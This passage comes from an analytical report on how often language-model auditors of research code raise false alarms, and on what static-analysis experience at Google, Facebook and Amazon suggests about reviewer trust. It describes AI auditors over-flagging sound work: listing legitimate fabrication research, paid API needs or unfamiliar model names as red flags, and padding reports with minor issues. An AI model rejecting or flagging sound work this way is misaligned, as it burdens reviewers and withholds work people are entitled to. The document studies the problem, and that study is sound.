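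The stricter prompts did catch more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o missed 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. When Mistral had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it rejected fewer correct programs, but the share of buggy programs it missed rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. In both cases the prompt seems to have moved the threshold for rejection more than it improved the model's judgement.

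The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. It also asks for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict is no, which may suggest to the model that "no" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen add that a longer prompt may imply stricter standards, such as good style or efficiency. They tested only one wording of each prompt, so it is hard to tell these possible causes apart.

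All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks are much simpler than research code, so the exact rates should not be applied to current auditors. The effect of the prompt is more likely to carry over, because auditors are still often asked for faults and fixes. For example, the audit of submission 284 has a section headed "Key Red Flags". One entry is the empty API-key fields, although the auditor acknowledged that these were "expected for submitted code". Researchers are supposed to remove their keys before publishing code, but the heading may have encouraged the auditor to list the empty fields anyway.

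Auditors that find real errors can still pad their reports. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* lists overemphasising minor issues and misreading details as weaknesses of AI review. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings (83.2%) from the paper's own specialised audits.

### Specifications that leave a question open

Ambiguous task descriptions may account for some of the rejections in Jin and Chen's study. Suppose a task says "return the largest number in a list" and a program crashes on an empty list. A benchmark that never tests an empty list will count the program as correct, while an auditor may object that it fails on valid input. The task description does not settle which is right. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference program may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a task. All five models rejected correct programs more often on MBPP, where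 a task is usually described in one sentence, than on HumanEval, where the description normally includes examples, and vague descriptions may explain part of that difference.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that language models gave for 4,190 false rejections of programs. The largest group, 48.2%, claimed that the program's logic was wrong. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 11.7% misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the claims concerned what the program did, though the reason a model gave may differ from why it rejected the program.

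Research descriptions often leave more unspecified than programming exercises do. A team might write that it removed outliers but not give the cutoff, and an auditor checking for a particular cutoff will report a mismatch. Dong and Chen's rule about sources was similarly incomplete, and Dong's first SciCode instructions were unclear about what each program had to do.

A finding is more reliable when it cites a written commitment, because a reviewer can check it without guessing what the authors intended. Submission 213 listed the output files that its archive was supposed to contain, and the auditor found that several were missing.

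### Unusual but legitimate choices

BadScientist studies fabricated papers, so it has to contain instructions for fabricating them. The auditor wrote that this was "the point of the research", but still listed the instructions as a red flag of medium impact. It did the same with the synthetic data in the generated papers. In both cases, it had enough information to dismiss the flag.

Submission 157 was a case study of one person's collaboration with an AI system over 37 days. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on the submission found no critical fault in the code and described the research as honest and transparent, but gave an overall rating of "medium-high concern", mainly because the study had a single participant. This does limit what the paper can show, since the person may simply have become better at using the system, as the paper acknowledges. But a reader who sees that rating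 in a code audit will probably assume that something is wrong with the code. The auditor also complained, more relevantly, that the files included no code for one of the paper's percentages, 17.2%.

The only critical issue in the audit of submission 197 was that the code needs paid access to OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service. The paper studies groups of agents built on language models, so its code has to call a language model. The cost is an obstacle to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, and a reviewer may want to know about it, but it is not an error in the research.

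### Why a false finding reads like a true one

The auditor writes its explanation to fit its verdict and the files it has read, so the explanation can be fluent, and much of its detail will be accurate, even when the verdict is wrong. The configuration file in submission 284 does contain "gpt-5" on the line that the auditor cited. But the auditor relied on the unstated and mistaken assumption that no such model exists, which a reviewer who checks only the citation will not discover. Severity ratings are no better as a guide, since the auditors used "critical" both for the random numbers in submission 295 and for the model names in submission 284.

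False explanations are usually consistent with their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. On MBPP with the longest prompt, GPT-4o judged only 17 of its own explanations unclear or contradictory, although it had wrongly rejected about 450 correct programs. A reviewer looking for explanations that made no sense would have caught few of those false alarms.

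Correct rejections can also have faulty explanations. Jin and Chen found that the models nearly always described the symptom of a bug correctly, for example "incorrect output", but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. These percentages may understate the models' accuracy. In one published example, a loop that counts digits stops at 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to this condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the problem missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

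Newer models can still mix accurate and invented details. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 helped review the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the result files, but it misdescribed the purpose of one script and wrongly stated that the study lacked a particular test. The author noticed that the model's account of the design was inconsistent and went back to the source documents. This is one author's account of one session, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show why a reviewer who has checked the numbers in a finding still has to check the claims around them.

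A model can write a false finding in seconds, but the time needed to refute it depends on the claim. A search disproves the claim about OpenAI's models, and running the script would test the claim about NumPy. A vague claim that the logic is wrong can take much longer. If the auditor gives an input that it says makes the program fail, the reviewer can try it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work through the program until they are satisfied that it is right. Jin and Chen found that claims of faulty logic often came without a testable example. Many agents once endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so asking more models is not a safe way to shorten the review.

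### What a stronger model can and cannot fix

Stronger models should misread fewer files and make fewer calculation errors. The two models that Dong tested on data tables had very different false-positive rates. Letting the auditor run code should also help. The auditor of submission 213 would have seen at once that the evaluation code crashes. Jin and Chen tried something similar by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests, and the average false-positive rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. This drop overstates the benefit, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which every correct program should pass. But it still suggests that many of the false alarms were about behaviour the auditor could have checked by running the program.

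Newer training data only postpones the problem of outdated knowledge. Training data from 2026 will cover GPT-5 but not anything released after training ends. A good auditor with a search tool would account for its knowledge being several months old and look up an unfamiliar name before calling it fictitious.

It is less clear whether stronger models will stop being too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in Jin and Chen's study, yet on MBPP it rejected more correct programs than GPT-4o or Gemini when asked only for a verdict. Strictness also depends on the prompt, which the people running the audit control. They can tell the auditor which unusual features of a study are intentional and whether to raise objections to the research design.

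An auditor can't determine what is in a repository it can't open, or what whoever wrote a vague instruction meant, however capable it is. At best, it can identify the missing information and request it. If models improve mainly at reading and calculation, such requests will probably make up a growing share of the remaining false alarms. They are also among the slowest for a reviewer to resolve, because the person who did the research may have to answer them.

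## How false-positive rates turn into reviewer workload

If two teams use the same auditor, the one whose experiments go wrong less often will spend a larger share of its checking time on false alarms.

### From rates to precision

Suppose an auditor reads N experiments and a share p of them contain an error. If its recall is r, it raises rpN correct flags. If its false-positive rate is f, it also raises f(1 − p)N false ones, because (1 − p)N of the experiments are sound. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

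precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 experiments. The first three rows use the rates that Dong measured for a single reading of scientific code, 61.7% recall and 19.8% false positives. The last row keeps the same recall but lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The assumed checking time is ten minutes per flag, which is of the same order as the time Tencent engineers spend on a static-analysis warning.

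| Share faulty | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Checking time | Time per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8% | 31 | 188 | 14% | 36 hours | 71 minutes |
| 20% | 19.8% | 123 | 158 | 44% | 47 hours | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 19.8% | 309 | 99 | 76% | 68 hours | 13 minutes |
| 5% | 0.5% | 31 | 5 | 87% | 6 hours | 12 minutes |

If 5% of experiments are faulty, the reviewer spends about 31 of 36 hours on false alarms. If 50% are faulty, the review takes longer, but most of the time goes to real errors. Fault rates across most of this range occur in practice. Just under 5% of the outcomes that people checked in ReproBridge were invalid, and *SAGA* (2026), a paper on detecting security flaws, cites a study of software defects in which prevalence ranged from about 7% to 32%.

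The 14% precision is a rough figure. Dong's 95% intervals run from 47.9% to 75.9% for recall and from 12.9% to 27.2% for the false-positive rate. Precision would be about 8% with the lowest recall and highest false-positive rate in those ranges, and about 24% with the highest recall and lowest false-positive rate.

The ratio of recall to false-positive rate, r/f, is about 3.1 for Dong's auditor, so the auditor is about three times as likely to flag a faulty experiment as a sound one. If 1 experiment in 20 is faulty, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 before the audit and about 3.1 to 19 after a flag, which gives the 14% precision in the table. Even perfect recall would raise r/f only to about 5 and precision to 21%. Lowering f can raise precision far more, because f can shrink by a much larger factor than r can grow.

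*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be false. Faulty experiments are much more common than break-ins, so research auditors can tolerate higher false-positive rates than Axelsson's detector, but a rate of 19.8% is still very high when most of the work is sound.

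### Why a half-faulty test set overstates precision

Test-makers have good reason to include a high share of faulty items, because measuring recall takes a reasonable number of them. If only 5% of items were faulty, a test-maker would need 2,000 items to get 100 faulty ones. Raising the share can leave recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, but precision rises with the share the test-maker chooses.

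Dong's test on general-purpose code shows the size of the effect. A model wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Of the programs that passed the tests the model could see, 910 also passed a hidden set of tests and 110 failed it. Dong gave the auditor all 110 defective programs but only 150 of the correct ones. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33 defective programs and 24 correct ones, for a precision of 58%. At the same rates, it would have flagged about 146 of all 910 correct programs, lowering its precision to about 18%.

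The gap is wider when errors are rarer. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as checkers of bibliography entries, some of which described papers that did not exist or got their details wrong. Faulty entries made up 54% of the main test set, but Kim and colleagues assume a rate of about 2% in real conference submissions. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the faulty entries and flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. Its precision is therefore about 71% on the test set but would be about 4% at that 2% rate, or one real problem in every 25 flags.

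A test set in which half the entries are faulty can also make the auditor that raises more false alarms look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the faulty entries but flagged just 5.0% of the valid ones. Its F1 score on the test set was 0.627, below both GPT-5.1's 0.766 and the roughly 0.70 that flagging every entry would have scored. But if only 2% of citations are faulty, Gemini's precision is 16%, four times GPT-5.1's. In 1,000 real citations at that rate, GPT-5.1 would find about 17 faulty ones and raise 403 false alarms, while Gemini would find about 10 and raise 49. A venue might still prefer GPT-5.1, but it would have to review about 350 more false alarms to catch about seven more faulty citations.

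Kim and colleagues point out that prevalence doesn't affect which of two auditors ranks higher on precision alone, because that order depends only on r/f, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. Prevalence does affect whether either auditor is usable.

Correcting for prevalence is not enough if the auditor's own rates change between the test and real use. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers published after its training data ended. Kim and colleagues tried several prompt wordings on four models, and the wording alone moved the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends estimating the false-positive rate from the harmless traffic that a system will meet in use, and reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences. A team that already runs an auditor can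 more simply check a random sample of its flags, which measures precision directly without assuming values for p, r or f.

### High precision beside a high false-positive rate

The opposite problem appears when nearly every item in the test is faulty. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) collected coding tasks automatically from GitHub and used language models to judge whether each task's description matched its tests. They compared three models with two human annotators. The last column of the table is calculated from their recall and false-positive rates.

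| Who judged the tasks | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 5% were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.6% | 92.1% | 61.5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 88.4% | 42.3% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 37.0% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Senior annotator | 96.4% | 99.1% | 30.8% | 14% |
| Lead annotator | 96.3% | 96.3% | 30.8% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a precision of 93% despite a false-positive rate of 62% because few of the test tasks were sound. The paper doesn't give the number of positive or negative tasks, but all five rows fit a test set of 216 positive tasks and 26 negative ones, or 89% positive. If these counts are right, Claude correctly flagged 199 positive tasks and wrongly flagged 16 of the 26 negative ones. Those 16 errors were a small share of its 215 flags, even though they covered most of the negative tasks.

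The paper also does not define "positive" in the table, but it treats GPT-5's low recall as a failure to catch problematic tasks. A positive is therefore most likely a flawed task, and a false positive a sound task that the model rejected. If the labels were reversed, the arithmetic would be the same, but a false positive would be a flawed task that the model accepted, and the table would have quite different implications for the reviewer's workload.

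The models' precision is close to that of the senior and lead annotators, as the commentary notes, but this is not very informative because an auditor that flagged every task would have reached 89%. The false-positive rates separate the models from the people better, though they are imprecise because only 26 tasks were sound. The 95% interval for Claude's 62% false-positive rate is roughly 43% to 78%.

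If 5% of the tasks were flawed and these rates held, Claude would flag about 630 of every 1,000 tasks, and 584 of those flags would be false. Checking all 630 flags at ten minutes each would take 105 hours. The human annotators' precision would also be low, at about 14%, the same as that of Dong's auditor at that prevalence.

### What a pass is worth

A reviewer also needs to know how far to trust the items that the auditor did not flag. The chance that a passed item contains an error is

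(1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

In the example with 5% of experiments faulty, the auditor passes 781 of the 1,000, and about 19 of those are faulty. A pass therefore only halves the chance of an error, from 5% to 2.5%, which is useful but much weaker evidence than "the audit found no problems" suggests. If half the experiments were faulty, a passed experiment would still have a 32% chance of containing an error.

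Reducing false alarms barely lowers the chance that work the auditor passes contains an error. Cutting the false-positive rate from 19.8% to 0.5% lowers that chance from 2.5% to 2.0%, while raising recall to 90% at the original false-positive rate would lower it to about 0.7%. When errors are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines how reliable flags are, so lowering it saves reviewers time, but the reliability of a pass depends largely on recall.

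When errors are very rare, work that passes an audit is probably sound even if the auditor can't detect errors. In Axelsson's network, a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but 99.998% of the records were harmless to begin with, so the same would be true with a detector that never raised an alarm. A pass should be judged by how much it lowers the chance of an error from what it was before the audit.

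Finding the remaining 19 errors by hand would mean reviewing all 781 passed experiments. At ten minutes each, which is optimistic when the reviewer has no finding to start from, this would take 130 hours, or nearly seven hours per error.

### Many checks on one item

An audit usually involves more than one check. A rulebook might ask about units, data leakage, random seeds, missing baselines and many other things, and each question is another chance to object to a sound experiment. If k checks are independent and each has a false-positive rate of f, a sound item gets through all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one check flags it is therefore

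1 − (1 − f)^k

Thirty checks with a false-positive rate of 2% each would together flag about 45% of sound items. In the example with 950 sound experiments, they would wrongly flag more than 430, even though each check looks quite accurate on its own. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.17%.

Real checks are rarely independent. If all thirty raised false alarms on the same items, they would flag only 2% of sound items, and if their false alarms never overlapped, they would flag 60%. The average is 0.6 false findings per sound item in every case, but overlap concentrates them on fewer items. This saves the reviewer time if the findings share a cause, because the reviewer can then dismiss several after one look at the file.

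When one model reads the same programs repeatedly, many of its false alarms recur. At the single-reading rate that Dong measured on scientific code, eight independent readings would have flagged about 83% of the correct programs, but the eight actual readings flagged 36.0%. The same unclear instruction may have caused the repeated false alarms.

The overlap also limits the benefit of rereading. Eight independent readings would have caught nearly all the defective programs, but the measured recall was 72.8%. An auditor that returns the same verdict every time gains nothing from another reading. In Dong's test on general-purpose code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, and eight readings added only 3.0 points to its recall. GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts varied more, and its recall rose by 19.3 points.

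Readings from different models can overlap less than repeated readings from one model, so pooling them can catch more defects but also raise more false alarms. Dong pooled twenty readings from three models on the general-purpose code. Together they caught 48.2% of the defective programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, compared with 30.0% and 16.0% for eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra alone. Both results count a program as flagged if any one reading flagged it. Requiring several readings to agree would reduce false alarms but catch fewer defects.

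### When a flag is worth checking

A low precision does not by itself mean that a reviewer should ignore an auditor. Checking a flag pays when

precision × value of catching the error > cost of the check

At 14% precision and ten minutes a check, reviewers spend an average of 71 minutes for each real error they find, as the first table shows. Checking a flag is worth the time if catching a real error saves more than that.

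A minor error, such as a wrong axis label on an internal plot, might waste 20 minutes of a colleague's time. Checking a flag for it takes ten minutes and, at 14% precision, saves just under three on average. Checking would save time overall only if more than half of such flags were correct. For an auditor with Dong's recall and 5% of experiments faulty, that would require a false-positive rate of about 3% or lower.

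Now suppose the error is a data leak, and a team would spend 80 hours building on the false result before discovering it. The same ten-minute check saves over 11 hours on average, and it would be worth making even if only one flag in 480 were correct.

The rule must use the precision for the specific kind of finding, because an auditor may be right in most of its flags about leaks but wrong in most of its flags about labels. The value of catching an error is also less than the full damage it could do, because someone might have found it later anyway, the reviewer may not recognise the problem even when the flag is correct, and the repair takes time.

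Averages can also mislead a team deciding whether to make its auditor stricter. If 5% of 1,000 experiments are faulty, moving from one reading to eight at Dong's measured rates would catch between five and six more errors and raise about 154 more false alarms. Checking all the extra flags would take nearly 27 hours, or almost five hours for each additional error. The first reading takes 71 minutes per error, so a team could reasonably use one reading and skip the other seven.

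The right operating point therefore depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of security scanners, argues that a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% rate. If those rates are shares of sound items and 5% of 1,000 items are faulty, the first tool finds about 32 more errors and raises 270 more flags in total. Reviewers would spend about 83 minutes checking flags for each extra error found. That is worthwhile for a flaw that would let an attacker into a live system, but probably not for a minor bug that a developer would notice the next day.

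A team can also choose where to use the auditor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers, where more false alarms are tolerable and attacks may be more common. Suppose a team could pick out 200 of the 1,000 experiments, and those 200 contained 40 of the 50 errors. Auditing only those would produce about 56 flags, 25 of them correct, and checking them would take a little over nine hours instead of 36. The team would miss about six of the 31 errors that auditing every experiment would have caught. It would save this time only if it could tell in advance which experiments were risky.

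Reviewers may not have time for every flag that passes the break-even test. A reviewer with ten hours can check 60 of the 219 flags in the first example, and would find eight or nine errors by choosing them at random. They would do better to start with the flags with the highest expected value per minute of checking. A probable data leak that takes an hour to check could therefore come well before a doubtful label that takes two minutes.

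## What static analysis taught about false alarms and trust

Ranking flags by expected value helps only if reviewers keep opening them. Programmers have been getting reports from static analysis tools for decades, and companies that build or run those tools have published detailed accounts of when programmers stop opening them.

### Why an analyser has to approximate

Suppose one function looks up a value and another uses it. If the lookup can return nothing, the program may crash. To be certain whether it can crash, an analyser would have to work out every state the program can reach on any input. Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, and a loop can add an unlimited number. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and it follows that no analyser can always answer questions like this correctly. Practical tools therefore reason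 about a simplified version of the program.

The simplification can cause either false alarms or missed bugs. An analyser that assumes the lookup might return nothing will warn about safe code, and one that assumes it always succeeds will miss real crashes. It helps to follow the calls further. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, describe a bug that their analyser, Infer, found in OpenSSL by tracing a missing value through calls five procedures deep. But some doubtful cases always remain, and a tool that doesn't report them will miss some real bugs. *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* (2023), a paper from GrammaTech, which sells such tools, calls both kinds of error inevitable.

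### When users stop reading

Coverity began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the company's account of that experience, Bessey, Block and colleagues wrote that developers start to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports are false positives. The figure is a rule of thumb from dealing with customers, so there is no reason to expect a sharp change at exactly 30%.

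The article also gives a commercial reason to worry about false positives, which Pandita (2016) highlights in a review. An expensive tool needs an influential supporter inside the customer's company, and that person usually has at least one enemy. The enemy can use false positives against the supporter, so the company might drop a tool that some of its programmers find worthwhile.

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but 14 complained about the tools' output, a category that included false positives, poor organisation and the number of warnings. Nineteen had trouble understanding what the warnings meant, why they mattered or what to do about them.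 Some said that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented the results better.

These counts show which complaints were common in a small group, but not how much each one reduced use. Everyone in the study had used static analysis tools, so the study could not show why some people never try them.

Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, the Java tool whose warnings Ayewah and colleagues classified. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company tried three times to make FindBugs part of its developers' routine. The first attempt, in 2006, put the warnings on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In the second, a small team filed bug reports for the most important warnings. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the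 warnings described real bugs that were not worth fixing.

The third attempt posted the warnings during code review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool after too many effective false positives, which are warnings that developers take no positive action on. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 developers were using the command-line version, 20 of them just once.

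### Google's 10% ceiling

Tricorder is the system that Google built after these failures. It runs many separate analysers on each proposed code change and posts their findings as comments. Each comment has a "Not useful" button, which also lets the developer send a bug report to the people responsible for that analyser. A reviewer can click "Please fix" instead, and if the analyser has suggested a correction, the author of the change can click "Apply fix". Google calculates a rate for each analyser:

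not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

In the 2015 account, an analyser at 10% or above went on probation, and its authors had to show that they were improving it. Above 25%, Google could turn it off immediately. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a stricter policy by 2018, under which the Tricorder team disabled any analyser above 10% until its authors had improved it. Few stayed off permanently. The 10% limit did not come from an experiment. According to a footnote in the 2018 article, its first author chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies.

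The button can reveal a fault quickly. One analyser of documentation in Java code had come off probation when a new bug sharply raised its not-useful rate in week 24 of 2014. Its developer used the clicks and bug reports to find the cause and released a fix in week 33.

Across all analysers, the rate was usually around 5% in late 2014. This is lower than the share of findings that developers ignored, because the formula counts only clicks. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings and received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the other findings concerned unchanged lines, which the review tool hid by default, and Google could not measure how many findings developers saw. A warning that a developer reads and ignores is an effective false positive by Google's definition, but it does not affect the rate. Many developers also fix problems in their own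 editor without clicking anything, which makes the rate too high. Sadowski and colleagues fairly call the clicks a good signal of annoyance. The 5% click rate should not be compared directly with Coverity's 30%, because they measure different things.

### Why one bad warning affects the others

Google's early style checkers show how distrust of one checker can spread to others. Code review once had settings that let each developer hide results from particular checkers. The C++ checker was also running on Objective-C files and producing useless warnings, so Objective-C developers hid the results of every style checker. Google eventually had more than 35 style checkers, so one misapplied checker could lead developers to miss useful warnings from all the others.

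Developers who hid the results also hid the fault from the people who could fix it. When Google removed the personal settings, developers complained immediately, and the Tricorder team traced the complaints to this fault and several others. A checker for web pages proved so rarely helpful that Google disabled it. Developers had worked around both problems on their own, which made the tools seem better than they were.

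Trust can also spread. Google's developers at first worried that an analyser that suggested more readable Java would be too noisy, but they later asked for more of its suggestions. By January 2018, about 2,500 projects had turned on at least one optional analysis. These are Google's accounts of its own product, but they are plausible because developers usually can't tell whether a warning is right without investigating it, so they rely on how earlier warnings from the same source turned out.

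This is also why a correct warning can do as much harm as a false one. In 2014 Google introduced a check for calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, *%s*, and ignored others that programmers knew from similar functions. About once a week, a developer counted as many placeholders as values and reported that the check was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team changed the message to state that only *%s* worked.

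One analyser drew complaints, but none of them involved a false positive, so the analysis itself did not need improving. For another analyser, misread messages caused 75% of the bug reports filed through Tricorder. The warnings were true in both cases, so an accuracy test would have missed both problems.

### When the warning arrives

Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that developers fix more of the issues an analyzer finds when they see them during code review. At first, Infer ran every night on the company's whole Android codebase. Its team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team believed it had brought the false positive rate below 20%, yet developers fixed almost none of the issues. When Infer began commenting on new code changes during review, the fix rate rose above 70%. Distefano and colleagues attribute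 the difference to the deployment, since the analysis and its false positive rate were the same.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. First, a report about old code interrupts a developer's current work and makes them recall a different problem, while an author whose change is under review already has the code in mind. Second, the nightly reports were often irrelevant to the people who received them. The person who introduced a bug may have left the company, and whoever inherited the code may never have worked on that part.

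The comparison was uncontrolled, and more than the timing changed. The nightly run reported problems anywhere in the existing app, but by default the review comments covered only problems that the code change had introduced. Testing and use tend to expose the worst bugs in old code, so the remaining ones may deserve less attention. The first group was also tiny. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is hard to explain by the mix of bugs alone.

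In Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the repository. According to the 2018 article, the repository figure was lower because tests and human reviewers had already caught many of the serious errors in that code.

Timing also affects which warnings people want. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) surveyed 56 developers for *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, and 71% said they paid attention to different kinds of warning depending on whether they were writing code, reviewing it or checking an automated build. A developer might welcome a warning about naming during review but find it irritating while still trying to make the program run.

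### What a fix rate leaves out

Facebook's fix rate avoids the main weakness of Google's clicks because it counts the warnings that developers ignore, but Amazon's experience shows that it misses other things. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues studied five rules in CodeGuru Reviewer, which comments on code changes at Amazon. They counted a rule's warnings as fixed if the rule flagged an earlier version of a change but not the version the developer merged.

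The fix rate favours rules with easy fixes. A developer can usually remove a password from the code straight away, but replacing a weak encryption method may take months because other programs have to switch at the same time. A developer may also agree with a warning but deal with it in a separate change, which the fix rate counts as ignoring it.

The fix rate can also fall because a rule is working. One of the five rules warned developers who opened streams of files without closing them. Of the 246 developers who were warned, 142 (58%) fixed the problem in the same review. Later, 62 of the 246 submitted another change to which the rule applied. Forty-eight of them wrote code that triggered no warning. The other 14 were warned again, and 4 fixed the code while 10 did not.

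The fix rate in this second round was therefore only 4 in 14, or 29%, even though 77% of the developers had needed no warning. Developers who accept a rule stop triggering it, so the warnings go increasingly to people who disagree with it. All five rules' fix rates eventually settled near 20%, which made the good rules hard to tell from the bad ones.

Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest also tracking how often developers write relevant code that a rule accepts. On this measure, the file-stream rule did much better than one about naming the expected owner of a storage location. But the study followed only people who had already received a warning, and some of the 48 might have written acceptable code without it. The paper presents its results as an experiment on a small amount of real data and claims no statistical significance.

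### Where noisy tools survive

Some developers tolerate far more false alarms than these accounts suggest. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that when he was a graduate student, people assumed nobody would use a tool with a high false-positive rate. He had since noticed developers on various projects sifting through many false positives in case a few were real. He quotes a description of a very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged sound code, both seemingly at random, but was still worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed.

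O'Callahan's post is short and anecdotal, and he was unsure what had changed. A reader who thought he recognised the tool agreed about its behaviour but called it "the bane of my existence". Still, the observation makes sense, because a serious enough bug can justify checking many false alarms.

Facebook applies the same reasoning. It tolerates more false positives for security and privacy problems than for possible crashes, and more for crashes than for style. It also changes who receives the warnings. Zoncolan, its security analyser, sends findings on new changes to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to raise them with the author. Security engineers can also search findings for the whole codebase, much like the nightly list that Infer's users ignored. Reading such reports is part of a security engineer's job but an interruption for most developers. People acted on more than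 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) also provides evidence that static analysis can be worth the effort despite its false alarms. The study examined 35 projects at three organisations whose developers kept detailed records of their time and the defects they fixed, and used these records to model what would have happened without the tools. At one organisation, the model estimated that 1.9 defects per thousand lines would remain after testing without static analysis, compared with 1.2 with it. Each tool found defects that other checks had missed, and fixing them early generally took less time than fixing them later. At a second organisation, the tools made little difference to total effort.

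Nichols did not measure false positives or their effect on the work. At the organisation with the clearest benefit, developers recorded only the time they spent fixing problems during static analysis, so the recorded effort may leave out time spent dismissing false warnings. Some developers complained that the tools produced too many warnings and slowed them down. The organisations were also unusually disciplined about quality and record-keeping. The study is decent evidence that the warnings developers accepted were worth having, but it doesn't show how many false warnings a team can handle before the benefit disappears.

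### What carries over to language models

The lessons about people should mostly still apply, because they depend more on the reader's time and knowledge than on how the tool works. A researcher who has just refuted three of an auditor's findings will probably read the fourth less carefully, whether it came from a rule or a model. Clear explanations should matter at least as much for research code, where the reviewer may not know the method.

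Good timing may help less when an AI system wrote the experiment. An author who receives Infer's comment during review has just written the code and still remembers the details, but the human reviewer of an AI-written experiment may never have known them, however early the warning arrives. It may help more to send the finding first to the system that wrote the code, as CrossAudit does.

These percentages are hard to achieve when errors are rare. In the earlier example, with 5% of experiments faulty and 61.7% recall, keeping wrong flags to 30% of all flags would require a false-positive rate of about 1.4%, and keeping them to 10% would require about 0.4%. Dong's auditor had a false-positive rate far above both. The better auditor in ReproBridge came close to meeting Google's limit, with 11.4% of its flags wrong.

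Google's way of enforcing its limit is harder to copy with a language model. Each Tricorder analyser is a known piece of code. Its developers can run it over existing code before release, check a sample of the results by hand and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. If it annoys people, Google can switch it off, and those warnings stop. A language model's findings don't come from a fixed list, so a "Not useful" click does not identify a piece of code to remove. The team can instruct the model to stop reporting a certain issue, but it may report the issue again in other words, or stop reporting real errors of a similar kind, as may have happened when Dong narrowed the instructions for scientific code.

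A written rulebook restores some control, because if every finding has to cite a rule, a team can calculate a not-useful rate for each rule and rewrite or delete the worst ones. This works best for narrow rules. A broad rule, such as one against data leakage, covers many different mistakes, and a model can be right about one and wrong about another. The team would also have to measure the rates again whenever it changed the model.

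A language model may also describe the same problem differently on each run. Infer avoids reporting an old problem as new by comparing the bug type and the stable parts of the message, but matching a model's repeated findings takes more than comparing text. The Google team could also fix the formatting warning for everyone by editing one message, whereas a model writes a new explanation for each finding. That explanation can be clearer than a stock message and refer to the specific code, which would address some of the complaints Johnson and colleagues heard, but it can be just as clear when the finding is false.

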